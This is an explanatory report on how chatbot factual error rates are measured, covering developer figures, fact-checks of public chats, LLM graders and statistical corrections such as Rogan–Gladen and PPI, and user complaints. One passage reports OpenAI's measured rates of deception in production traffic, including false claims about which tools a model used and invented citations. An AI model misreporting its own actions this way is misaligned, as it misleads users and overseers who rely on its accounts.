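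Comparing models within one card is safer, because they presumably faced the same prompts and the same grader. In the December figures, the share of claims that were false was 27% lower for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for GPT-5 Thinking, and 21% fewer of its answers had a major error. Lyubimova put the drop at roughly 30 to 40%, which better fits the comparison with GPT-5.1. OpenAI more cautiously described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

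That caution may be justified. If each model had answered a separate random sample of prompts, it would take about 2,100 answers per model to show that a difference between 7.3% and 5.8% was unlikely to be due to chance. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce that number. Lyubimova mentions thousands of prompts, so the difference may well be real, but the published results don't include margins of error.

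The December tests also seem to have included models without browsing. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that draws on Mashable's coverage, gives average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, apparently without browsing. If these are shares of answers with a major error, and Lyubimova's figures are for models with browsing, then turning browsing off multiplied the rate by 1.4 to 2.3. Both assumptions seem likely.

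OpenAI also used a language model to sort the prompts by topic. GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% on each of five topics: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. Saturn's much higher failure rate for financial advice, 57%, includes incomplete answers, which OpenAI's test would count as free of errors if all their claims were true.

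### Estimates from other developers and later models

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, published an estimate for Grok 4.1 in late 2025. It used a stratified sample of real questions, meaning that it divided the questions into groups and sampled from each. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* gives the result as 4.22%, down from 12.09% for the earlier model, Grok 4 Fast. Both models answered without extended reasoning but could search the web.

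xAI sampled only requests for information, so the 4.22% is not a rate for all of Grok's traffic. It is also a macro-average (an average of percentages), in which a short answer can count as much as a long one, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's claim-level rates. For example, if one answer has 1 false claim out of 2 and another has 1 out of 30, pooling the claims gives an error rate of 6%, but averaging the two answers' percentages gives 27%.

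Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI's published claims about factual accuracy have mostly been relative, like the improvements for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Peters in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. The error rate can't be worked out from a relative figure alone, since drops from 20% to 9.5% and from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%. No newer factual error rate for a developer's whole production traffic appears to have been published, although one may exist in a little-noticed document.

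OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a replay test that could produce a factual error rate if it also labelled false claims. Using conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last reply in each conversation, labelled the new replies automatically and estimated how common each kind of problem would be across all traffic. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in every 2,100 replies. OpenAI used the test for disallowed content and deception, and repeated it for disallowed content with GPT-5.5.

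Two other sets of results in OpenAI's system cards are easy to mistake for factual error rates in ordinary conversations. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its definition of deception covers made-up facts and citations, but it also covers false claims about which tools the model used and excludes honest mistakes. OpenAI also publishes results for its Production Benchmarks, which test for disallowed content. These benchmarks use real conversations, but OpenAI deliberately chose difficult ones and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

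### Fact-checks of public conversations

Researchers outside the companies can check conversations that people have agreed to make public. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a study of what users value, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked 50 random conversations from PRISM, a collection in which paid participants from 75 countries talked to various language models.

Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, morals or politics, and only 12 answers contained factual claims. Nine of those 12 had at least one error. The errors were mostly plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or invented book titles credited to real authors. Some were false statistics that reputable sources also repeat. The researchers separately counted two more conversations in which a model claimed it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to do so.

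The error rate was 75% of the 12 factual answers, or 18% of all 50 conversations. OpenAI's figures are ambiguous because they could use either kind of total. If GPT-5 Thinking's 4.8% applied only to answers with factual claims, and such answers were as rare in ChatGPT as in this sample, about 1.2% of all its answers would have a major error.

Both percentages are very uncertain because there were so few conversations. The 95% confidence interval is 47% to 91% for factual answers and 10% to 31% for all conversations. The researchers spent no more than 30 minutes on each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they had found no reputable source by then, so some of the errors may be claims that were merely hard to confirm. The conversations date from late 2023, so the models are almost three years old. For these reasons, the study is weaker evidence of how often today's chatbots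 are wrong than of how much the error rate depends on whether all conversations or only factual answers are counted.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are larger public collections, each with about a million real conversations, and other researchers have built several tests from them. According to Ren and colleagues, none of those tests was designed to detect hallucinations in the conversations themselves, and theirs was the first to consist entirely of real exchanges. Their figure of 19.6% for answers that contradicted facts is close to the 18% from PRISM, but the PRISM interval is so wide that the agreement means little. Fact-checking a few thousand recent public conversations would provide a useful comparison for the developers' estimates, though people who agree to share their chats may ask different questions from those who don't.

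### What these samples leave out

Developers' samples can also miss people, because some users opt out of having their conversations used and a developer that respects this may have to exclude them. This biases the sample if those users ask different questions from everyone else. For example, if people with medical or legal problems are more likely to opt out, the sample will contain too few of the questions on which an error could do the most harm. OpenAI notes that its replay test complies with its privacy policy, but doesn't estimate how the excluded conversations differ from the rest.

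Because the conversations are private, nobody outside OpenAI can draw a second sample, regrade the answers or find out why GPT-5's figures changed between August and December. OpenAI also decides which results to publish, and it has a commercial interest in low error rates. The figures may still be accurate, and OpenAI did publish an unflattering 22% for o3, although it was about to replace that model. An outside auditor with access to the conversations could answer questions that the published figures leave open.

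In a replay test, a new model continues a conversation in which the earlier replies came from an old model. The new model might have handled that conversation differently, and it may repeat a mistake from an earlier reply that it would not have made itself. The test also stops at the new reply, so it records one error for a wrong date whether the person would have questioned it and received a correction, or accepted it and asked three more questions that depended on it.

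The new model may also lack the files, search results or other context that the old one had. OpenAI acknowledges that this context is hard to reconstruct and that traffic changes over time. In its earlier research, the method could predict whether a problem would become much more common after release, which is a weaker test than predicting the exact rate. People may also start asking harder questions once they learn that a model can handle them, which a sample of old prompts can't include.

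A developer can avoid some of these problems with a live trial, in which a random group of users gets the new model before its general release. OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's deception rate on traffic from such trials. Grading factual claims in the same traffic would give an error rate for conversations that the new model itself had conducted, including users' follow-up questions.

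## Checking the answers and correcting for the grader's mistakes

The published error rates for GPT-5 and its successors depend on a grader, a language model that labels statements as true or false. Real conversations have no answer key to check the grader against. It can miss errors, and it can mark true statements as false. When most statements are true, these false alarms can easily outnumber the errors it catches.

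### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Most grading of long answers follows a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). They asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people, split each answer into "atomic facts" (short statements, each with one piece of information) and had annotators check every statement against Wikipedia. Splitting was necessary because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged about 35 facts per biography. Wikipedia supported 58% of them, and the annotators marked another 10% as irrelevant.

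SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. It also splits each sentence into atomic facts, according to *VeriFact* (2025), but it uses a search engine to find evidence. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only checkable statements, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025). The full procedure now has five steps.

1. Split the answer into statements that make sense on their own, so that "It opened in 1889" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889".
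2. Drop statements that nobody can check, such as opinions.
3. Search for evidence on each remaining statement.
4. Label the statement true, false or undecided.
5. Rate how serious each false statement is.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on public question sets, it used another model, o3, to list the factual claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer, and used a web browser to mark each claim true, false or unsure.

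Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people check 170 answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading claims that had circulated on Japanese social media. A language model split the answers into statements, and three professional annotators judged each statement using up to ten web pages from approved sites.

| Verdict | Statements | Share |
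|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Not checkable | 175 | 9.1% |

The claim-level error rate is 21% if it covers only the statements that the annotators could decide. If it covers all checkable statements, it could be anywhere from 14% to 47%, depending on how many of the undecided ones were false. More searching might not have helped much, since all but two of the 1,913 statements had at least one page of possible evidence. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer explains how it counted undecided statements. (The questions came from misinformation, so none of these rates is typical of ordinary use.)

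Some statements also change from true to false over time, so a grader that checks an old conversation against today's web may mark a statement as false although it was true when the chatbot made it. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of their questions had answers that could change, so they attached a date to every verdict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr largely avoided the problem by running their checks the day after their last conversations.

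Niwa and colleagues rated each statement's importance by whether it directly answered the question, was supplementary or was irrelevant. About a quarter of the statements were direct answers. Among the statements the annotators could judge true or false, 22% of the direct answers were false, as were 22% of the supplementary statements. All six language models they tested as graders were less accurate on the direct answers. A grader's average accuracy may therefore overstate how well it judges the most important statements.

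Human checking cost about $7.50 per statement, or roughly $85 per answer. At that price, checking the 1,800 answers needed to measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point would cost about $150,000, which gives developers a reason to use machines instead.

### Where splitting and searching go wrong

FActScore's original method passes each sentence to a language model separately, so a statement such as "he won it twice" may reach the grader with no indication of who won what. Newer methods seem to have mostly solved this. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a comparative study, two of the researchers read 410 extracted statements and found one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that were unclear on their own. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a grader for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits, but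 correcting them barely changed the overall score.

Splitting too little can do more damage. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes graders that accepted a compound statement after finding evidence for only part of it. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting raised a grader's accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific claims, but by only 0.2 points on single-fact claims. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that a bad split can also produce a wrong verdict even if the grader judges every part correctly. For example, "the drug is safe unless you drink alcohol" may be true, but a grader that receives only "the drug is safe" should reject it.

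Searching is probably the weaker step now. The graders that Niwa and colleagues tested became less accurate when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. When they also had to choose the source, the gap between the best and worst graders tripled. *MedScore* (2025) also reports that the verification method greatly changes the factuality score of medical answers.

A grader may also treat missing evidence as proof of an error. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by Perplexity, a chatbot with web search, that their annotators had marked as unsupported. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were marked as unsupported mostly because Wikipedia did not mention something it presumably would have included if it were true. Five were subjective, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one involved an inconsistency within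 Wikipedia.

### How well graders agree with people

OpenAI had people independently judge claims that its production grader had extracted. The people agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. It concluded that the grader was good enough to use.

This explanation is plausible. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a similar check. Experts re-examined 30 disagreements between a grader and a dataset's original human labels, without knowing which verdict was whose, and sided with the grader in 28. But a check that covers only disagreements can't find errors that both the grader and the original labelers missed.

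The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's error rates. In the production test, the grader marked 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims as false, the highest rate of the four models. Suppose the people had labeled a typical sample of those claims either true or false. If they disagreed with the grader on 25% of the sample, then at least 12.1% of the sample must have been claims that the grader accepted and the people rejected. For gpt-5-thinking, with an error rate of 4.5%, that figure would be at least 20.5%, or four fifths of all disagreements. This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors than the people did. OpenAI may have used a sample with an unusually large number of suspected errors, or counted "unsure" as a disagreement. In either case, the 75% is a poor guide to the grader's accuracy on ordinary traffic.

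Other graders have matched people more closely. *Peerify* (2026) reports that automated labels agreed with a human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims from peer reviews of scientific papers. In *NewsBench* (2026), an AI grader of news claims was better at confirming supported claims than at identifying false ones, but about 85% of the claims it marked as false were false or open to reasonable doubt.

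People often disagree with each other too, especially when a verdict requires judgment. When Min and colleagues had pairs of annotators compare biographical facts with Wikipedia, the pairs agreed on 88% to 96% of them. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators the passage behind each original verdict, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the statements. The experts in *NewsBench* reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.39 on the test set. *VeriTrail* (2025) reports a score of 0.68 for claims where every annotator felt sure, but 0.38 where at least one did not. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), annotators agreed on 52.4% of examples chosen because they might be ambiguous or mislabelled.

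Some of this disagreement comes from the annotators and some from the statements. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that a tired or distracted person may label the same claim differently on two occasions, and that someone with strong prior beliefs may consistently favour one label. These mistakes matter because researchers measure a grader against people's labels.

### Why false alarms matter most when errors are rare

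A grader's sensitivity is the share of false statements that it catches, and its specificity is the share of true statements that it passes. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's statements are false and that the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 10,000 statements, it would produce these results:

| Statements | Number | Marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Actually false | 500 | 400 |
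| Actually true | 9,500 | 475 |
| All | 10,000 | 875 |

The grader marks 8.75% of statements as false, but more than half of those are true. Its verdicts are still right for 94% of all statements. A grader that marked every statement as true would catch no errors and still be right 95% of the time, so overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader when errors are rare.

False alarms also make improvements look smaller than they are, as they do in counts of complaints. If the developer cut the true error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 6.9%.

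When errors are common, the same grader understates the error rate instead. If half of all statements were false, it would report 42.5%, because the errors it missed would outnumber its false alarms. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true error rate of 20%. This canceling may help explain why an automated version of FActScore could estimate the human scores with an error of less than 2%. About 35% of the relevant facts in ChatGPT's biographies were unsupported, so missed errors could offset many of the false alarms. A grader that did well on the models of 2023 may therefore overstate the error rates of newer, more accurate models.

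### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The reported rate has two parts, real errors that the grader catches and true statements that it wrongly marks as false:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

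In the example, the correction gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade other models. It defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the grader passes, so its definitions of sensitivity and specificity are the reverse of those used here.

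The correction works only if both properties of the grader are known accurately. The next table applies it to the same reported rate of 8.75% with different assumptions.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 97% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 92% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 91% | below zero |
| 70% | 95% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 4.4% |

A mistake of two or three points in the specificity changes the result far more than a mistake of ten points in the sensitivity. Yet many studies estimate specificity from a small set of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and measured its specificity on 94 dissimilar pairs. It got 91 right, or 96.8%, but with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%. In the table above, a specificity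 in that range could give almost any answer from zero to more than 8%.

A very low reported error rate limits how many false alarms there can be. OpenAI's grader marked 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims as false, so it must have passed about 99% or more of the true ones. Missed errors could still change the estimate considerably. If the grader caught 80% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the true ones, the true error rate would be about 0.4%, but if it caught only 40% and raised no false alarms, the rate would be 2%.

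If the grader reports no errors, the formula can't estimate how many it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns in an AI system that handled transactions, and reported none in one batch of conversations. Only a separate human check could show how many failures it had missed. Sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the reported rate, so sensitivity measured on single statements can't be used to correct the share of answers that contain an error.

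### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A developer could avoid the grader's mistakes by having people check a random sample. If they find 100 false statements out of 2,000, the estimate is 5%, and the 95% confidence interval is approximately

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of statements),

or 4.0% to 6.0%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) tries to improve on this by also using the grader's labels on a much larger sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI measures the grader's average mistake on the small sample, where both kinds of label exist, and subtracts it from the grader's rate on the large one:

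PPI estimate = grader's rate on the large sample − (grader's rate − human rate, both on the small sample).

Suppose the grader marks 8.75% of 100,000 statements as false, and 9% of the 2,000 that people also checked. People found 5% of those 2,000 to be false, so the grader's rate was four percentage points too high. Subtracting those four points from 8.75% gives a PPI estimate of 4.75%. This is slightly below 5% because the grader happened to mark a larger share of the 2,000 as false than of the 100,000.

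A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's information by a weight that is smaller when the grader is less reliable. In the example, the best weight is about 0.44. The next table compares the methods using Chen and colleagues' formulas, assuming that the people are always right and the statements are independent.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 100,000 statements | 8.75% | ±0.2 points |
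| People alone, 2,000 statements | 5% | ±1.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, both samples | 5% | ±1.4 points |
| PPI, both samples | 5% | ±1.1 points |
| PPI++, both samples | 5% | ±0.8 points |

The grader alone gives a precise but wrong answer. Both Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI are less precise than using the human checks alone, because the grader makes more mistakes than the chatbot does. PPI++ is as precise as about 3,000 human checks, which is a useful but modest saving. A better grader would help more. If its specificity were 99%, the margin of error for plain PPI would fall to ±0.6 points.

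Lee and colleagues also find that human checks alone can be more precise than a corrected grader. Their formula implies that, at an error rate of 5%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 96% on both for the Rogan–Gladen correction to be more precise than human checks. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human checks.

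They still prefer Rogan–Gladen to PPI because it works even when errors are more common in the human-labelled set than in the data being measured. That happens when researchers deliberately collect difficult examples and reuse them for years. PPI needs human labels from a random sample of the traffic being measured. A developer with access to its own traffic can draw such a sample, so PPI++ is probably the better choice for that developer.

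Rogan–Gladen makes its own demanding assumption, that the grader is equally accurate on both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when it isn't. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions from a public test, and was much better at judging Qwen 2.5's answers than Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of human labels made the error worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma 3 ahead but exaggerated its lead to 14.9 points.

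Researchers comparing chatbots should therefore check a sample of each model's answers by hand. Otherwise, a new model may seem more accurate only because its mistakes are harder for the grader to detect. *Verify with Caution* (2025) similarly reports that automatic graders misjudge accuracy by different amounts for different systems.

All these corrections also assume the human labels are correct. If OpenAI is right that its grader finds real errors that people miss, correcting the grader's results to match human labels would make the estimate less accurate. It would be better to have experts review the cases where the grader and the people disagreed, along with a random sample of those where they agreed.

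### Why statements from one answer are not independent

The formula for the confidence interval assumes that statements are independent, but statements in the same answer share a question, a topic and often a source. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the awards all wrong. In the chatbot-written biographies that Min and colleagues checked, later statements were less accurate than earlier ones, perhaps in part because one error led to another. The grader's mistakes can cluster too, for example if it judges several statements using a web page it has misread.

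Suppose that each answer contributes k statements and that ρ is the correlation between errors in the same answer, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means that all the statements in an answer are right or wrong together. The effective number of independent statements is then

number of statements / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If 200 answers contain 10 statements each and errors within the same answer have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 statements give about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. At a 5% error rate, this increases the margin of error from ±1.0 to ±1.3 percentage points. Adding statements from the same answers reduces the margin less than adding new answers.

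The same formula applies to answers within a conversation. Ren and colleagues annotated two answers in each of 400 conversations, and hallucinations in the two had a correlation of about 0.56. The 800 answers therefore give only about as much precision as 510 independent ones, so the margin around the hallucination rate of 31.4% should be ±4.0 points instead of ±3.2.

Allowing for clustering does not always change the confidence interval much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr allowed for clustering within conversations, and their 95% interval for the share of accurate claims was 95.3% to 96.1%, almost the same as the simple formula gives. But accuracy also varied between the 60 policy issues, so an interval meant to cover other issues too would probably be wider.

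The cluster bootstrap does not require an estimate of the correlation. It draws whole answers at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the error rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The confidence interval spans the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a version with 10,000 repetitions that resamples whole scientific papers. This version also varies the grader's sensitivity and specificity each time, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the grader as well. For chatbot traffic, the natural unit to resample is the conversation, or the user if some people contribute many conversations.

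## Collecting complaints and reading them correctly

Even a perfect grader measures only chatbots' errors, not what users say about them. The number of complaints depends on the error rate p, the noticing rate d, the false alarm rate f and the reporting rate r. It means little unless we know who could have complained and what the total was. The main sources of complaints differ in whose complaints they can include and in which totals their percentages are based on.

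| Source | Who can appear in it | What a percentage is usually a share of |
|---|---|---|
| App reviews | People who installed an app and chose to review it | Reviews, often only those with certain words |
| Thumbs-down buttons and flags | Users who bother to press the button | Rated answers, or only those rated badly |
| Corrections typed into the chat | Users who carry on after a bad answer | Conversations, often chosen for another reason |
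| Surveys | Anyone in the sample, including people who never complain | People |
| Incident and court-case databases | People whose case reached a journalist or a court | Nothing, since the databases only list cases |

None of these percentages is a share of all answers, which is what a comparison with the response-level error rate needs.

### App reviews

For *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues searched three million reviews of 90 AI apps for complaints about hallucinations. People posted the reviews on Google Play and Apple's App Store between January 2022 and December 2024, before GPT-5 was released.

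Three million reviews were too many to read, so the researchers filtered them by keyword. About 350,000 reviews contained a word that suggested the user was talking about AI, such as "bot" or "answer". About 20,000 of those also contained a phrase that suggested an error, such as "wrong info", "makes no sense" or "made up". Two researchers then read 1,000 of the 20,000 and found that 350 clearly reported a hallucination.

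The abstract gives the prevalence of such reports as about 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000. Dividing the same 350 reviews by other totals gives very different percentages.

| Total | Reviews | The 350 confirmed reports as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews collected | 3,000,000 | 0.012% |
| Reviews with an AI word | 350,000 | 0.1% |
| Reviews with an AI word and an error phrase | 20,000 | 1.75% |
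| Reviews that someone read | 1,000 | 35% |

The 1.75% is a share of the 20,000 reviews that already looked like complaints about AI errors, not of all reviews, users or answers. Even for those 20,000 it is probably much too low, because it would be correct only if none of the 19,000 unread reviews reported a hallucination.

The number of candidate reviews that reported a hallucination depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000, and the paper gives two conflicting descriptions. According to one passage, they drew reviews at random from each category of app. According to another, they took the 1,000 reviews that an algorithm had ranked highest for error words, negative tone and low star ratings. If the sample was random, the best estimate is that 35% of the candidates, or about 7,000 reviews, reported a hallucination. If the researchers took the top-ranked reviews, the true number is at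 least 350 but probably well below 7,000.

The paper's accuracy figures fit a random sample better than a sample of only reviews the algorithm had flagged. Massenon and colleagues report that 65% of the reviews their algorithm flagged were real hallucination reports, and that it found 78% of all such reports among the 1,000. Both figures can be true only if the algorithm flagged about 420 of the 1,000 reviews. If it had flagged all 1,000, the first figure would have been 35%.

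Seven thousand reports would be 0.23% of the three million reviews, but the keywords must have missed some reports. A review that reads "Says Sydney is the capital of Australia. Uninstalled" contains no phrase from the published list. The keywords also matched irrelevant reviews, such as "I've made up my mind, best AI ever", so someone had to read the matches.

"Hallucination" is a broad term here too. Massenon and colleagues sorted the 350 reports into seven types, including pictures of people with three hands and assistants that suddenly use slang. Incorrect facts made up 38% and invented information 15%, so roughly 185 reports were about factual errors in the usual sense. Another 25% were about nonsensical or irrelevant output. The researchers had only the reviews, so they could confirm that a user was complaining about an error but generally not that the app had made one.

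Of the reviews the researchers read, 40% of those for educational apps reported a hallucination, compared with 30% for general chatbots. This doesn't show that educational apps make more errors, because reviewers of general chatbots may use the same keywords for a wider range of complaints.

Reviews with a confirmed hallucination report averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting one. Users who notice such errors are probably unhappy about them, but if the ranking did determine the sample, part of the gap comes from how reviews were selected, because low ratings moved a review up the list.

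Massenon and colleagues warn that their estimate applies only to the filtered data, but they still call hallucinations a "low-frequency type of error", which the 1.75% can't establish. A person may have hundreds of conversations with an app and write one review of it, or none. Calculating the rate of complaints per answer would require the number of answers the apps gave in those three years, which the study doesn't have.

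Sorting reviews by topic avoids relying on error words to find complaints. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Promises of Developing Generative AI Apps*, used a language model to label the topics in 676,066 Google Play reviews of 173 apps, after removing reviews with no useful information. The labels were 91% accurate in the best set-up. Users tended to rate the AI features well, but ratings in reviews about the quality of the content fell over time, which AlMulla and colleagues attribute to rising expectations. If they are right, complaints can increase while the answers stay the same or improve. The apps include image generators, so the trend is not specifically about facts.

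### Thumbs-down buttons and typed corrections

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Pressing one takes much less effort than writing a review, and the developer can see which answer the user disliked. But a thumbs-down alone does not show why the user disliked it.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) breaks down chatbot failures by cause. The researchers built a set of 1,000 test cases from the logs of a popular AI assistant in China, starting with 71,221 conversations in which users had given explicit negative feedback. Several of the researchers work on Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. In the final set, factual errors account for 6.8% of the failures, while excessive length and poor formatting together account for 34.7%.

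It would be wrong to conclude that the assistant makes factual errors in 6.8% of its answers, because the set contains only answers that users disliked. Nor does the figure show what share of all dislikes factual errors cause, because Hong and colleagues changed the mix in several ways:

- They used only conversations from people who had joined an opt-in programme.
- They screened out risky subjects, including politics, drugs and self-harm.
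- They had language models debate whether each answer was really deficient and the question hard enough to be useful. This kept 58.5% of the conversations and rejected 32.7%.
- They capped the common types of task, so that most of the 12 types have about 100 cases each.

The debate probably removed many good answers that users had disliked. It may also have removed real errors on questions that were too easy to make a good test. The cap matters because factual errors are presumably more common in some tasks than in others. If factual errors caused 20% of dislikes on general information questions and 3% on everything else, they would cause 4.8% of failures in the test set, about a tenth of which is general information. At the same rates, if half of all real dislikes concerned general information, factual errors would cause 11.5% of them overall.

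Even an unfiltered breakdown of dislikes wouldn't give an error rate, because it doesn't show how many errors users left unreported. If 68 of every 1,000 dislikes are about factual errors, there were 6,800 such errors if users press the button for 1% of them, and 68,000 if they press it for 0.1%. Users can tell that an answer is too long without knowing the subject, but they have to know the right date to notice a wrong one, so factual errors could be common and still be a small share of dislikes. An answer the researchers classed as too long may also contain a false statement the user didn't notice.

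The people who press the buttons are not typical users either. Hong and colleagues grouped users by how many likes and dislikes they had given in 30 days, and about two thirds of the cases came from people classed as "silent" or "light" responders. The researchers had to limit how often the same user appeared and set minimum shares for some of the rarer groups. Without such limits, a few people can dominate the count. If 10 of 1,000 users flag 20 answers each and another 100 flag one each, the first 10 supply two thirds of the flags.

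Some users type a complaint instead of pressing a feedback button, such as "that's not right, the museum closed in 2019". In the *UXBench Pro* cases, 11.5% of users complained in words and 39.7% made some attempt to get a better answer. These users had all given negative feedback already, so the percentages don't measure how often users in general respond to a bad answer in those ways. They do suggest that a developer who searched only for typed complaints would miss most of the dissatisfaction that the buttons record. Counting only button presses may also miss typed complaints, since a user who has just typed a correction may see no reason to press a button.

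Typed corrections can be more informative than a thumbs-down because users often explain what they think is wrong. A developer could check a random sample of them against reliable sources to see how many were justified. Counting them takes some care because a message like "No, I meant the other one" may correct the chatbot's facts, its reading of the question or the user's own wording. The count also leaves out people who stop using the chatbot after a bad answer.

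### Surveys

A survey asks everyone in its sample, so it can reach people who never press a button or write a review. This largely removes the reporting rate r from the equation and comes closer to measuring perceived errors directly. However, a survey relies on memory, and its results are shares of people.

In August 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults. According to its report, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% often got news from chatbots, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. About half of those who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes came across news there that they thought was inaccurate. This includes the 16% of chatbot news users who said it happened often or extremely often. Another 22% said it happened rarely or never.

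Only a quarter of US adults get news from chatbots. Half of them see inaccurate news at least sometimes, which is about one in eight US adults, and 16% see it often, which is about one in 25.

These figures give the share of users who at least sometimes think a chatbot's news answer is wrong, not the share of answers that are wrong or that users think are wrong. Someone who doubts one of five answers a month might say "sometimes", and so might someone who doubts ten of 200. The same survey result could therefore come from different rates of perceived error per answer. Suppose that "at least sometimes" means at least one perceived error among all the answers a person remembers, and that perceived errors are independent. For half of users to have perceived an error, the rate would have to be 3.4% if everyone remembers 20 answers, but only 0.7% if everyone remembers 100.

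Pew's question is also about what people *think* is inaccurate, so the result includes false alarms and leaves out errors they didn't notice. A third of chatbot news users said they generally find it difficult to determine what is true, 24% said they find it easy, and 42% were not sure.

Other surveys ask for a general opinion of accuracy, which is even further from a count of errors. In a Pew survey on health information, 18% rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. The other 82% may include people who thought the chatbots fairly accurate and people who weren't thinking of any particular answer, so the figure doesn't show how many had received wrong answers.

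Survey results also depend on whether the respondents are users or the whole population. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily. If a survey asks all adults about accuracy, many of the answers therefore come from people who know chatbots mainly from the news. In a survey of users, someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who asks fifty a day, although the second person sees far more errors.

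### Incident and court-case databases

Some databases collect news reports of harm done by AI systems, and others collect court cases in which someone relied on a chatbot's invented citations. Their entries are usually better documented than app reviews. The false alarm rate is close to zero for cases in which a judge found that a cited decision does not exist.

However, these databases miss nearly all errors. For an invented citation to reach one, a lawyer or litigant has to file it without checking it, the other side or the court has to look it up, the court has to mention it in a document that others can find, and the compiler has to find that document. If a lawyer checks the citation and deletes it before filing, the databases don't record the error. News coverage is similarly selective, favouring errors that are funny, expensive or dangerous.

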